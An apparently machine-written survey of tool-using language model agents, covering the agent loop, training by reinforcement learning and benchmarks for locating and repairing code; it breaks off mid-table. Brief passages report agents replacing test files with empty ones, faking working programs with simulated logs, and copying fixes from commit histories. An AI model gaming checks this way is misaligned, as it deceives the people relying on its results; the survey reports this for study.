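# Tool-using language model agents for research: exploring codebases, model internals and mathematical structures

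## What does it mean for a language model to explore something with tools?

A tool-using language model agent is a language model that can run other programs, read what they return and decide what to run next. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but with tools it can also list the files in a directory, execute code, or submit a proof to a program that checks it. Software engineers use such agents to write and repair programs. Researchers use them to study how a large codebase works, what happens inside a neural network, or whether a mathematical conjecture holds.

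A codebase may run to millions of lines, a neural network consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and many mathematical structures are infinite. A language model can't take in objects this large or opaque all at once, so it has to explore them. Here, exploring means repeatedly looking at a small part, forming a guess about the rest, and using that guess to choose which part to look at next.

### The agent loop

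*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is ordinary software that prepares the model's input, runs the programs specified in the model's output and determines when to stop. *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, Lambert's lecture on how developers train such models, points out that the model can only emit tokens, the word fragments that make up its input and output. The model can affect the world only through the harness, which acts on those tokens.

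Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model reads. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a few facts such as the current directory, and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If the response is a plain message, the loop ends and the user reads it. If it contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, the harness executes the call. In Bolin's example, the call gives the `shell` tool the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness appends the call and its output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

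*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper on such agents, describes the loop in compact notation. The environment returns observations o₁, o₂, …, and the agent takes actions a₁, a₂, …. At step t, the agent has the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and picks its next action from a probability distribution π(aₜ | cₜ), called its policy. In a language model agent, the context is the text accumulated so far, and the policy is the model. The model's weights stay fixed during the investigation, so whatever the agent learns about the object it is exploring has to be in that text or somewhere the agent can fetch it from.

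Every model has a context window that limits how long the text can grow. The window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time, including both input and output. When a Codex conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the record with a shorter one. Other remedies include keeping notes in files and using subagents, which have their own context windows.

In a simple invented example of the loop, a user asks an agent what sales tax rate a small shop program charges on books.

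| Step | Tool call | Output added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` (list the files) | `README.md`, `billing.py`, `settings.py` |
| 2 | `grep -n "tax" *` (find lines containing "tax") | `README.md:4: All goods carry 20% sales tax.` and `billing.py:9: tax = price * rate_for(kind)` |
| 3 | `grep -n "rate_for" *` | two lines in `billing.py`, and `settings.py:1: def rate_for(kind):` |
| 4 | `cat settings.py` (print the file) | `def rate_for(kind): return 0.05 if kind == "book" else 0.20` |
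| 5 | `python -c "from settings import rate_for; print(rate_for('book'))"` | `0.05` |

The model now makes no tool call and answers that the program charges 5% on books and that the README is out of date. The agent could search for `rate_for` in step 3 only because it had found that term in step 2, since the user's question doesn't contain it.

### Memory, retrieval and exploration

Without tools, a model would have to answer the tax question from what it learned in training. This program wasn't in its training data, so it could at best produce a plausible rate.

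Retrieval-augmented generation is a common improvement on that. A search program finds passages that resemble the question and puts them into the prompt before the model starts. This is enough for many questions, but it would probably fail here, because the passage that best matches "sales tax" is the outdated line in the README, and the file with the right answer does not contain the word "tax". An agent can use each result to decide what to look for next, so it does not depend on a single search chosen in advance.

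That freedom can lower accuracy, as Yao and colleagues found when they tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the task in FEVER is to judge whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They compared reasoning step by step from memory with alternating between reasoning and calls to a simple Wikipedia tool, which returned the first five sentences of an article or the next sentence containing a given phrase. With the tool, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 60.9% on FEVER but fell slightly on HotpotQA, from 29.4% to 27.4%.

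The paper then examines 200 of the HotpotQA attempts to explain why. When the model worked from memory, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures; with the tool they accounted for none. But 47% of the failures with the tool were reasoning errors, including a tendency to keep repeating the same step, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best scores came from combining the two methods, so that the model fell back on memory when its searches didn't help, or searched when its answers from memory disagreed with each other. These percentages come from a 2022 model with a deliberately weak search tool and should not be applied to current systems. But it seems to us that, more generally, an agent's conclusions are limited by how well it chooses where to look.

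### From ReAct to a common protocol

ReAct, which appeared in October 2022, combined reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, so that a model could use a written thought to choose its next search and then revise the thought based on the result. Lambert thinks every modern agent still follows this pattern.

Four months later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Toolformer* that a model could learn to call tools from its own trial and error. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if seeing the call and its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold, compared with both seeing no call and seeing the call without its result. Training on the remaining calls produced a model that beat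 the far larger GPT-3 at completing factual statements. However, the model could not explore, because it made at most one call per input and could not feed one tool's output into another.

Code execution removed much of the need for specialised tools, since a model that can write and run a program can build the calculator, search or plot it needs. But developers still had to write a separate connection for every pairing of an application with a data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) proposed a common standard for these connections. Under the protocol, known as MCP, a program called a server wraps a capability and publishes a list of tools, which any compatible application can call by sending a message with the tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's own release notes for the July 2026 version report close to half a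 billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads measure use only loosely, but the standard has clearly spread. With MCP, a research laboratory can expose its own instrument or database once and use it with agents from different developers.

### How models learn to use tools

The first agents of this kind learned the routine from a handful of worked examples in the prompt, which proved unreliable. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied those examples and concluded that interleaving thought with action was not the source of ReAct's gains in sequential tasks such as the text game AlfWorld. Performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, and even trivial changes such as synonyms could hurt it. The criticism applies to prompting, and developers now rely mainly on training.

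They now do much of that training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the more successful behaviour more likely. *T1* (2026) describes a task for a terminal agent, one that works by typing commands, as including an instruction, a container and a verifier. The instruction might be to search hundreds of past versions of a program for the one that introduced a defect, then fix the defect. The container is an isolated computing environment that prevents the agent from doing damage outside it. The verifier is a set of automatic tests that the agent does not see and that score the result.

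*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recipe of this sort. The model makes 32 separate attempts at each task, with up to 64 tool calls in each. The verifier scores only the outcome, and nobody labels the individual steps. Like others in its family, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group average, then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the better attempts and lowers it for the worse ones. If all 32 attempts score the same, the procedure discards the group because there is nothing to compare. Lambert explains that developers generally exclude the tools' output from this calculation because the model should learn to use that output, not predict it.

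With this recipe, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, went from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks that tests check automatically. The standard errors were under two points, so the gain is real. It is less certain that the gain depended on the paper's own training tasks, because eleven of the twelve other task collections used in the same recipe also improved the model. The best of these reached 28.8%, which is within the margin of error, while the one that didn't help lowered the score to 15.9%.

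Commercial developers do the same thing on a larger scale. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacted with both real and synthetic environments, and *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) reports that the team's system runs tens of thousands of containers at once.

A model trained in this way can come to depend on the harness it practised in. Lambert cites Polar, an NVIDIA experiment that gave one model the same training on the same software bugs in two different harnesses. Before training, the model solved 34.6% of the benchmark in the familiar harness and 3.8% in the unfamiliar one. Training raised the second figure to 26.4% and barely changed the first. An agent's score therefore measures a particular model in a particular harness, and a poor score may be weak evidence of what the model could do in another.

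### Code, networks and mathematics

An agent uses the same loop to explore codebases, model internals and mathematical structures. The three differ in what the agent can observe, what it can change, and how it can tell that it has made a mistake.

| Object | The agent can observe | The agent can change | A sign of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase | the text of every file; the behaviour of the program when it runs | any line of the code | a test fails |
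| Neural network | outputs for chosen inputs; activations, the numbers that its parts produce along the way | the inputs; the activations; the weights | an intervention does not have the predicted effect |
| Mathematical structure | computed examples; the messages of a proof checker | its own conjectures, constructions and proofs | a counterexample turns up, or the checker rejects a step |

Code is the easiest of the three to explore because people wrote it to be read, its names usually mean something, and a failing test often points near the fault. An agent can read every number in a neural network without learning what any of them is for, so it has to experiment. Suppose it suspects that a certain component carries the name of the country when a model answers questions about capital cities. It can replace that component's activation during a question about France with the one recorded during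 a question about Japan, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo. This technique is called activation patching. In mathematics, the agent cannot alter the object it studies, but it can compute with examples and use a proof assistant such as Lean to check each step of a finished argument.

In all of these settings, an answer can pass the check and still be wrong. Ivison and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, audit the coding tasks they had generated for training. The audit flagged 76.4% as having verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% as giving the answer away in the files the agent started with. The researchers repaired what they could before training. These figures come from a model's assessment of machine-written tasks, and a mature software project may well have better tests, but the proportion is high enough to matter. Agents can also cheat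 the tests. Lambert, a *Tmax* co-author, reports that agents in that project sometimes replaced the test files with ones that did nothing, or faked a working program with simulated logs.

An intervention on a network is harder to interpret than a test, partly because the agent usually has to design it. If the answer changes to Tokyo, the component matters for that question, but it may not matter when the question is worded differently, and other components may perform the same function. Someone also has to decide how large an effect counts as support for the explanation.

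Proof checkers are the strictest of these tools, but they check only that a proof proves the formal statement. They can't check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If a translator accidentally assumes that some number is both greater than five and less than three, every conclusion about that number follows, and the checker will accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended statement.

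## How does an agent find its way around a codebase?

Assuming ten tokens a line, a codebase of 500,000 lines contains five million tokens. A context window of one million tokens would hold a fifth of it. In *NINJA*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited each agent to 32,768 tokens, enough for about 3,300 lines, or less than 1% of the codebase. The agent therefore has to work out where to look before it can repair or explain anything.

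Researchers call this task localization. The agent starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change, and has to find the relevant files, functions or lines. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and from benchmarks modelled on it. SWE-bench's reliability as a test of repair is in dispute. For each issue, the usual ground truth is the set of functions edited in the patch that the developers wrote to resolve it. This standard is narrow because it leaves out functions that are called in the edited lines but not edited themselves, even when it is impossible to write the patch without knowing what they do.

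### What each kind of search returns

The simplest method is text search from a shell, with commands such as `grep` and `cat`. It needs no index, and it covers configuration files and documentation as well as code. But the agent has to guess a string that occurs in the right place, and the faulty code may share no words with the bug report, just as `settings.py` never mentioned tax. A search for a common name such as `run` may return hundreds of lines with no sign of which one matters. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) classified the actions of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works only through a shell. Searching and reading made up most of its actions and continued throughout the repair, even after the agent had found a promising file.

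Embedding search doesn't require the query and the code to share words. A separate neural network converts each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The agent writes a query in ordinary language and receives the functions whose vectors are closest to the query's. However, a function can closely resemble a bug report without causing the bug. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one such index without an agent. The index's first five results included all the right files for 72.1% of issues, but all the right functions for only 34.8%.

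A graph records how parts of the code relate. A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, and a program can then extract the functions the file defines, the modules it imports and the calls it makes. This lets the agent request a function's callers and get a list of functions instead of lines of text. However, a syntax tree doesn't always show which function a call refers to. *SemNav* (Wei, Lei and Li, 2026) gives the example of `obj.run()`. The tree contains a call to `run`, but the codebase may define many functions with that name.

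A language server, the program behind the "go to definition" command in a code editor, can often determine which one it is. It analyses the whole project, infers the type of `obj`, and returns the file and line where the matching `run` begins. It can also list every place that refers to a given definition. But many things in a Python program are determined only when it runs. If the type of `obj` depends on a setting or on user input, the server may return nothing, and an agent that takes this to mean there is no connection will stop too early.

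### A designed interface and a fixed pipeline

In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent, which replaced the ordinary Linux shell with commands designed for a language model. These included a viewer that showed part of a file at a time, searches that returned short results, and an editor that rejected edits with syntax errors. The same model resolved more issues with these commands than with the plain shell.

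Xia and colleagues responded the same year with Agentless, in which the model never chooses its next action. A fixed program prompts the model to pick files from an outline of the repository, then to pick locations within those files, and then to write patches, which the program checks. Agentless was competitive with the agents of the time, so it was no longer obvious that free exploration was worthwhile. Its weakness, as Wei and colleagues point out, is that each step only narrows the search, so if the first step drops the right file, no later step can recover it.

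Their own tests of Agentless suggest it remains good at finding files but poor at finding functions. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, with Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, Agentless ranked a correct file in its top five for 86.3% of issues, compared with 88.3% for SemNav. Its top-ranked function was correct for 21.0% of issues, compared with 63.7% for SemNav. With Gemma 4B, a much smaller model, Agentless's function accuracy fell to 4.7%, so a fixed procedure does not make up for a weak model.

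### Counting a success

Those percentages count an issue as a success if the list includes at least one right location. This measure is called Hit@k, where k is the number of predictions that count. Accuracy at k, or Acc@k, is stricter and requires all the right locations:

Acc@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Gᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾]

Here N is the number of issues, Gᵢ is the set of true locations for issue i, and Pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the set of the agent's first k predictions. The bracket equals 1 if every true location is among those predictions and 0 otherwise. A location is a file at file level, and a particular function in a particular file at function level.

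Some studies report F1 instead, which also penalises wrong guesses. For predictions P and true locations G, F1 is 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

Suppose a patch edits three functions in one file, and the agent lists five functions from that file, including two of the three. The list counts as a success on file-level Acc@5 and function-level Hit@5, but as a failure on function-level Acc@5. Its function-level F1 is 4/8, or 0.5. If the patch had edited only one function, a list of five containing it would have an F1 of one third. Fang and colleagues can therefore report a function-level accuracy of 77.3% and an F1 of 29.4% for the same system.

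Even the same measure can give different results in different papers. On LocBench, another set of Python issues, Fang and colleagues report a function-level Acc@5 of 45.5% for the embedding model CodeRankEmbed on its own, while Chai and colleagues report 34.8% for the same model. Comparisons within a study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

### The right file and the wrong function

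Chai and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with seven models on LocBench's 560 issues to find out at what point agents go wrong. They examined the cases where the agent failed to name the right function. In 44% to 58% of these, depending on the model and the tools, the agent had already reached the right file. They call this problem premature anchoring, meaning that the agent settles on a prominent function, often a public wrapper or a request handler, before looking at its neighbours. In one case from GitPython, a library for working with version histories, embedding search returned mostly helper functions and left out `Git.execute`, the function the agent needed to find.

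RepoNav uses the same embedding search but groups the results by file. It scores each file by averaging two numbers, the similarity of its best fragment and the mean similarity of its best three, so that several good matches count for more than a single chance match. For the highest-scoring files, it shows up to two functions whose names match the query, a few others from the same file, and a shortlist of functions to inspect. Another tool, `list_symbols`, prints the names and line numbers of everything defined in a file, without the code.

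Function-level Acc@5, averaged over the seven models, was 44.1% with a shell alone, 48.4% with ordinary embedding search added, 50.9% with `list_symbols` added as well, and 55.7% with the full RepoNav display. File-level accuracy rose only from 73.3% with the shell to 77.4% with RepoNav, so most of the improvement came from choosing functions better within files.

The amount of structure the agent saw at once also mattered. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a list of files alone gave 32.6%, a fuller description of their contents gave 47.0%, and the compact version gave 52.1%. Agents with the compact version called `list_symbols` more often yet used 16% fewer tokens than those with the fuller one. But in a separate measurement with the same model, RepoNav used 62,400 tokens per issue, about twice as many as ordinary embedding search, and took 25 seconds instead of 16.

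### Keeping track of candidates

An agent that finds a good candidate early may lose track of it after twenty more tool calls. Wei and colleagues designed SemNav to keep candidates in a list outside the agent's running record. A text search on the issue fills the list before the agent begins. The agent then searches, follows links in a graph of the code and reads individual functions, marking each candidate as unverified, plausible or discarded, with reasons. When the agent follows a call whose target is unclear, the harness queries a language server and adds the answer to the graph. Before the agent submits, a second agent compares the plausible candidates and either confirms their order or returns a question to investigate further.

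With Gemma 4B on SWE-bench Lite, SemNav ranked a correct function in its top ten for 52.0% of issues, compared with 43.0% for the best of five other systems. Removing the language server lowered the share of issues with a correct file in the top ten by seven points. Removing the candidate list lowered the share of correct functions found in the top ten by 19.2 points, partly because the agent then returned an average of 1.5 functions instead of about ten. The largest model in these tests had 35 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the list would help a model that keeps better track of its own work.

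SemNav also saves space by replacing source code with short summaries. In a separate call, a model reads a function and its neighbours and summarises what the function does and how it might relate to the issue, with a few supporting lines. Compared with reading the full source, this cut the main agent's context by 48.2% and total token use, including the tokens used to write the summaries, by 25.4%. Liang and colleagues instead tried showing the model images of code. For large blocks at high compression, an image used 15% to 40% as many tokens as the text. The saving was smaller for the short passages a repair agent usually needs, and strong compression sometimes made the code unreadable.

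### Dividing the search between agents

NINJA splits navigation and close reading between different agents. A navigator searches for promising files and sends each one to an inspector, a subagent that starts with only the issue and the name of the file. The inspector reads functions, follows calls into other files if necessary, and returns a list of suspects with reasons and a record of what it visited. The navigator keeps the list of suspects and decides whether to send more inspectors.

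Fang and colleagues illustrate this with an issue from Django, a framework for building websites. A Django form has `Media` objects that list the JavaScript and CSS files it needs. Merging three or more could trigger a false warning about conflicting file orders, because an intermediate merge had imposed an order nobody requested. The agents, all running Qwen3-Coder-30B, searched as follows.

| Agent | Search | Result |
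|---|---|---|
| Navigator | files containing `MediaOrderConflictWarning` or similar text; files named `forms/widgets.py` | `django/forms/widgets.py` and `django/contrib/gis/forms/widgets.py` |
| Inspector A | classes and functions in the main `widgets.py` | `Media`, `MediaDefiningClass`, `media_property` and others |
| Inspector A | methods of `Media` | `merge`, `__add__`, `_js`, `_css` and others |
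| Inspector A | code of `Media.__add__` | joins the lists without checking their order |
| Inspector A | code of the warning's `__init__` method | an error |
| Inspector B | classes and functions in the `gis` file | three map widgets |
| Inspector B | methods of those widgets | nothing related to media |
| Inspector B | classes in the main `widgets.py` | `Media` and others |
| Inspector B | callers of `Media.merge` | `Media._js` and `Media._css` |

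Inspector A concluded from the code of `__add__` that the faulty check had to be in `merge`, then traced the calls that led there. Inspector B started in an irrelevant file, moved to the main one and identified `merge` independently. In its last search, it found that `_js` and `_css` were the only direct callers. That search was decisive because neither name suggests a warning or an ordering problem.

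The navigator's final list was `Media.merge`, `Media.__add__`, `Media._js`, `Media._css` and `media_property`. The developers' patch edited `merge`, `_js` and `_css`, so the list succeeds on function-level Acc@5 and has an F1 of 0.75. It would fail on Acc@3 because `__add__` is second, which pushes `_css` to fourth.

On SWE-bench Lite, NINJA with the same model reached a function-level Acc@5 of 71.1%. The best rival agent reached 39.0%, below the 54.0% for embedding search without an agent. The gap was narrower with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic: NINJA reached 76.3% and the best rival 68.3%.

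Most of the benefit seems to come from the separate context windows. Merging the navigator and inspectors into one agent lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 41.5%. The merged agent also used less than half as many tokens, so it may have searched less. But when NINJA was limited to 25,000 tokens in total, almost exactly what the merged agent used, it still reached 63.4%. With token use held about equal, dividing the context therefore raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points.

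### Reporting the right code

Agents can also read the right code and then leave it out of their answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A²AGENT*, found that this accounted for over 40% of failures in each baseline they examined with Qwen3-8B. They attribute it partly to reinforcement learning that scores only the outcome, since an attempt that finds the right function but doesn't report it gets no more reward than one that never finds it.

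A²Agent changes the rewards in two ways. The agent receives a reward at each step where it sees a true location for the first time. At the end, it receives one reward for the accuracy of its answer and another for the share of the true locations it saw that it included in the answer.

The method also compares individual actions instead of whole attempts. The model makes eight attempts at each issue, and the algorithm looks for steps in different attempts that followed the same one or two tool calls. The search tools only read the repository, so identical calls return identical results, and the steps are roughly comparable. For an action at step t, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that step onwards, giving later ones less weight, to get a return Gₜ. It then calculates how far this return lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

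Aₜ = (Gₜ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training gives more weight to actions that did better than the alternatives. This comparison is imperfect because two attempts can share the same last two calls even if the agent learned different things earlier in each.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues, A²Agent's trained 8-billion-parameter model had a function-level F1 of 41.0%. Standard training that scored whole attempts gave 34.3%. A²Agent without the reward for reporting and the comparison of similar steps reached 38.7%, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the agent as soon as it found something. The best competing open system, CodeScout, reached 40.3% with a 14-billion-parameter model, so A²Agent's lead at function level is less than one percentage point.

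### Different maps of the same code

These systems change the tools, the prompts and sometimes the training together, which makes it hard to tell how much the presentation of the code matters. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) kept the harness and model fixed and varied the map of the repository. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at its low effort setting. Some runs had only the ordinary file and shell tools. The others also had one of five maps, which showed how definitions nest, which functions call each other, which files import each other, what the documentation says, or all of these combined.

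| Task | Number of tasks | Success without a map | Success with a map | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty file in the Linux kernel | 152 | 71.7% | 75.7% to 82.9% | 25% to 39% fewer |
| Repair an issue (SWE-bench Pro) | 253 | 49.0% | 44.3% to 50.6% | 17% to 26% fewer |
| Fix a security flaw | 166 | 28.9% | 25.3% to 34.3% | 10% fewer to 2% more |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 161 | 44.7% | 37.9% to 47.8% | 1% to 12% more |

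On the kernel task, an agent succeeds if the faulty file is among the first ten it names. The agent with the combined map did best, solving 17 tasks that the agent without a map missed and missing none that it solved. The other differences are much less certain, because each agent attempted each task once. On security flaws, for example, the agent with the call map gained 18 tasks and lost 9. If the map had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight.

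Sepidband and colleagues also instructed the agents to use the maps, and in the repair task the harness forced a map query before the agent could read any files. Some of the token savings may come from these instructions rather than the maps themselves.

A map of calls can help an agent when calls connect the symptoms to the fault. In one kernel bug, the machine froze while copying files to a network drive. The symptoms suggested a file system problem, but the fault was two layers down, in network code. The agent with a call map followed it from one to the other and ranked the right file ninth, while the agent without a map missed the file after 42 actions. In another case, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. The driver loaded its firmware without a direct call, so the map didn't show the connection. The agent using the map ended up in power-management code, while ordinary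 keyword search ranked the driver first.

Maps can also lead agents to waste effort when the answer is obvious. One bug report named the faulty file, but the agent with the documentation map kept searching and used 27.7 times as many tokens as the agent without the map.

In the repair task, the maps made reading more efficient but barely raised the success rate. When the agent with a map failed a task that the plain agent had solved, the most common reason was that it found the right place but wrote the wrong patch. Other studies, including He and Roy's *SWE-Adept* (2026), find a closer link between localization and repair. Fang and colleagues cite *SWE-Adept* as earlier evidence of this link, and they also gave mini-SWE-agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, different hints on SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 28.8% of issues without hints, 45.2% with NINJA's predictions and 52.6% with the functions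 that the real patch had edited. Adding the functions called from the edited lines raised this to 57.2%.

These results may differ because some repair agents could do more of their own searching than others. In the experiment with hints, the agent used about 39,000 tokens per issue, while the plain agent on SWE-bench Pro used over three million. The two studies may count tokens differently, but the gap is large enough that the hints probably replaced searches that a less restricted agent would have made.

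### Does a strong model need more than a shell?

RepoNav provides the best-controlled evidence that specialised tools still help, because Chai and colleagues gave every model the same harness and interaction budget. The figures below are function-level Acc@5 on LocBench.

| Model | Shell only | RepoNav | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.4% | 43.4% | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.9% | 52.7% | 18.8 |
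| Qwen3-Next-80B | 33.9% | 49.8% | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 42.0% | 51.6% | 9.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 60.1% | 7.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5% | 63.2% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 68.9% | 6.4 |

The gain shrinks as the models improve, but it doesn't disappear. Ordinary embedding search helped less, adding 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B and nothing for Gemini 3 Flash, which could evidently find the same files with `grep`.

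The evidence for a plain shell comes mainly from Kim and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with a shell in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They reported a function-level F1 of 61.8%. RepoNavigator, a specialised system that finds definitions through a language server, scored 43.6% with the same model. The 18-point lead is large, but the researchers ran only the shell agent and took the RepoNavigator figure from earlier work, so differences in prompts or scoring could explain some of it.

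The harness also affected the score. The model scored 61.8% in a version of OpenHands without the patch-editing function. With that function, the same model scored 0.4%, probably because it went on to repair the bug instead of listing locations.

Wei and colleagues found that, with Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the shell-based mini-SWE-agent ranked the right function first for 53.0% of issues. SemNav did so for 63.7%, while Agentless and three specialised agents ranged from 7.7% to 39.0%. Results were less consistent with smaller models. Mini-SWE-agent was slightly ahead of those four systems with Gemma 4B, but 17 points behind the best of them with Qwen3.5 9B.

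Training can partly make up for a small model's weakness at searching code with shell commands. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-14B had a function-level F1 of 16.1% with shell commands, while CodeScout's 14-billion-parameter model, trained to search code the same way, reached 40.3%.

On this evidence, many specialised tools are no better than a shell for a capable model, and some are worse. But the best-designed ones add around five points for the strongest models in the RepoNav tests. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer at the frontier, and the downward trend in RepoNav's gains suggests that the advantage may be smaller for their successors.

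## Does an agent that finds the right code also understand it?

An agent can find the right function without knowing what it does for the rest of the program. A developer who understands a codebase can usually fix a bug in it, explain how its parts work together, and run it to get the intended results. Researchers test agents on each ability separately, using bug reports, questions about the code, and published papers whose results the agent has to reproduce.

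### Repairing a reported bug

In SWE-bench, the agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the developers fixed that issue, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others already pass on the old code and are included to catch patches that break something else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

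Scoring this way is automatic and takes little effort, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own patch, and a correct patch that works differently may fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the human-checked set of 500. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 26 problems, the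 tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description.

The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the defect rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective. A model working only from the issue description would then struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

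Some models evidently knew details of the fixes already. GPT-5.2 solved 31 benchmark problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly request, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. When a model may have memorised the fix, a passing patch is weak evidence that it worked out the fix from the code.

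OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Later in the year, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents that could run the code and tests reviewed them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall, but the true share could be higher because the reviewers didn't examine the other 445 tasks as closely.

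These faults can push scores in either direction. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers most often identified was weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 19.7%, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Agents can also find the answer in the repository itself, which takes some skill at searching but no understanding of the bug. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

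Agents do much worse when a task requires them to reason about connections between files. In *RepoMirage* (2026), frontier models' average success fell from 66.80% on ordinary repository tasks to 25.25% on four kinds of task that give fewer clues. It was lowest, at 17.19%, when agents had to follow a chain of dependencies through several files. The tasks with fewer clues may be harder for people too, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the original score came from shortcuts. But it suggests that an agent can resolve most ordinary issues and still be bad at tracing how a program fits together.

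*CrossSWE* (2026) points to a similar weakness in changes that span several repositories. Its researchers read failed attempts by five models and classified the main causes. The most common was inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. It accounted for 29.2% to 44.2% of failures in the four models for which the paper gives figures.

### Answering questions about how a system works

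A bug report often contains an error message or file name that leads almost directly to the fault, but questions about how a system works usually lack such clues. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Answering one takes information from an average of 8.7 functions in 3.2 files. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each answer with a reference answer and awards up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning.

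GPT-5.1 in the OpenHands harness scored highest, with 70.79 out of 100. But GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 with no access to the code, partly because a wrong answer can still earn points for clarity and relevance. With the harness, its correctness score rose from 9.62 to 12.26 out of 20, so even the best system missed more than a third of the correctness points. The judge in *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) scores accuracy, completeness and whether the answer refers to specific files and functions, but not clarity.

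Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-QA-Pro*, tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory. They chose 26 less familiar projects and discarded questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered well without seeing the code, which left 260. On these, tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correctness from 3.34 to 7.34 out of 10, and its total score from 27.69 to 40.67 out of 50. The selection inflates this gain because it removed questions that the model answered well from memory. But the total scores of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were not used in the selection, also rose by 9.7 and 11.1 points. Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly lower with tools, so exploration helps only if a model is able to use the tools.

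Both benchmarks sort their questions into the same twelve kinds. The table shows scores for some of these kinds, averaged across six models in SWE-QA and five commercial-scale models in SWE-QA-Pro, all working as agents.

| What the question asks about | SWE-QA (out of 100) | SWE-QA-Pro (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
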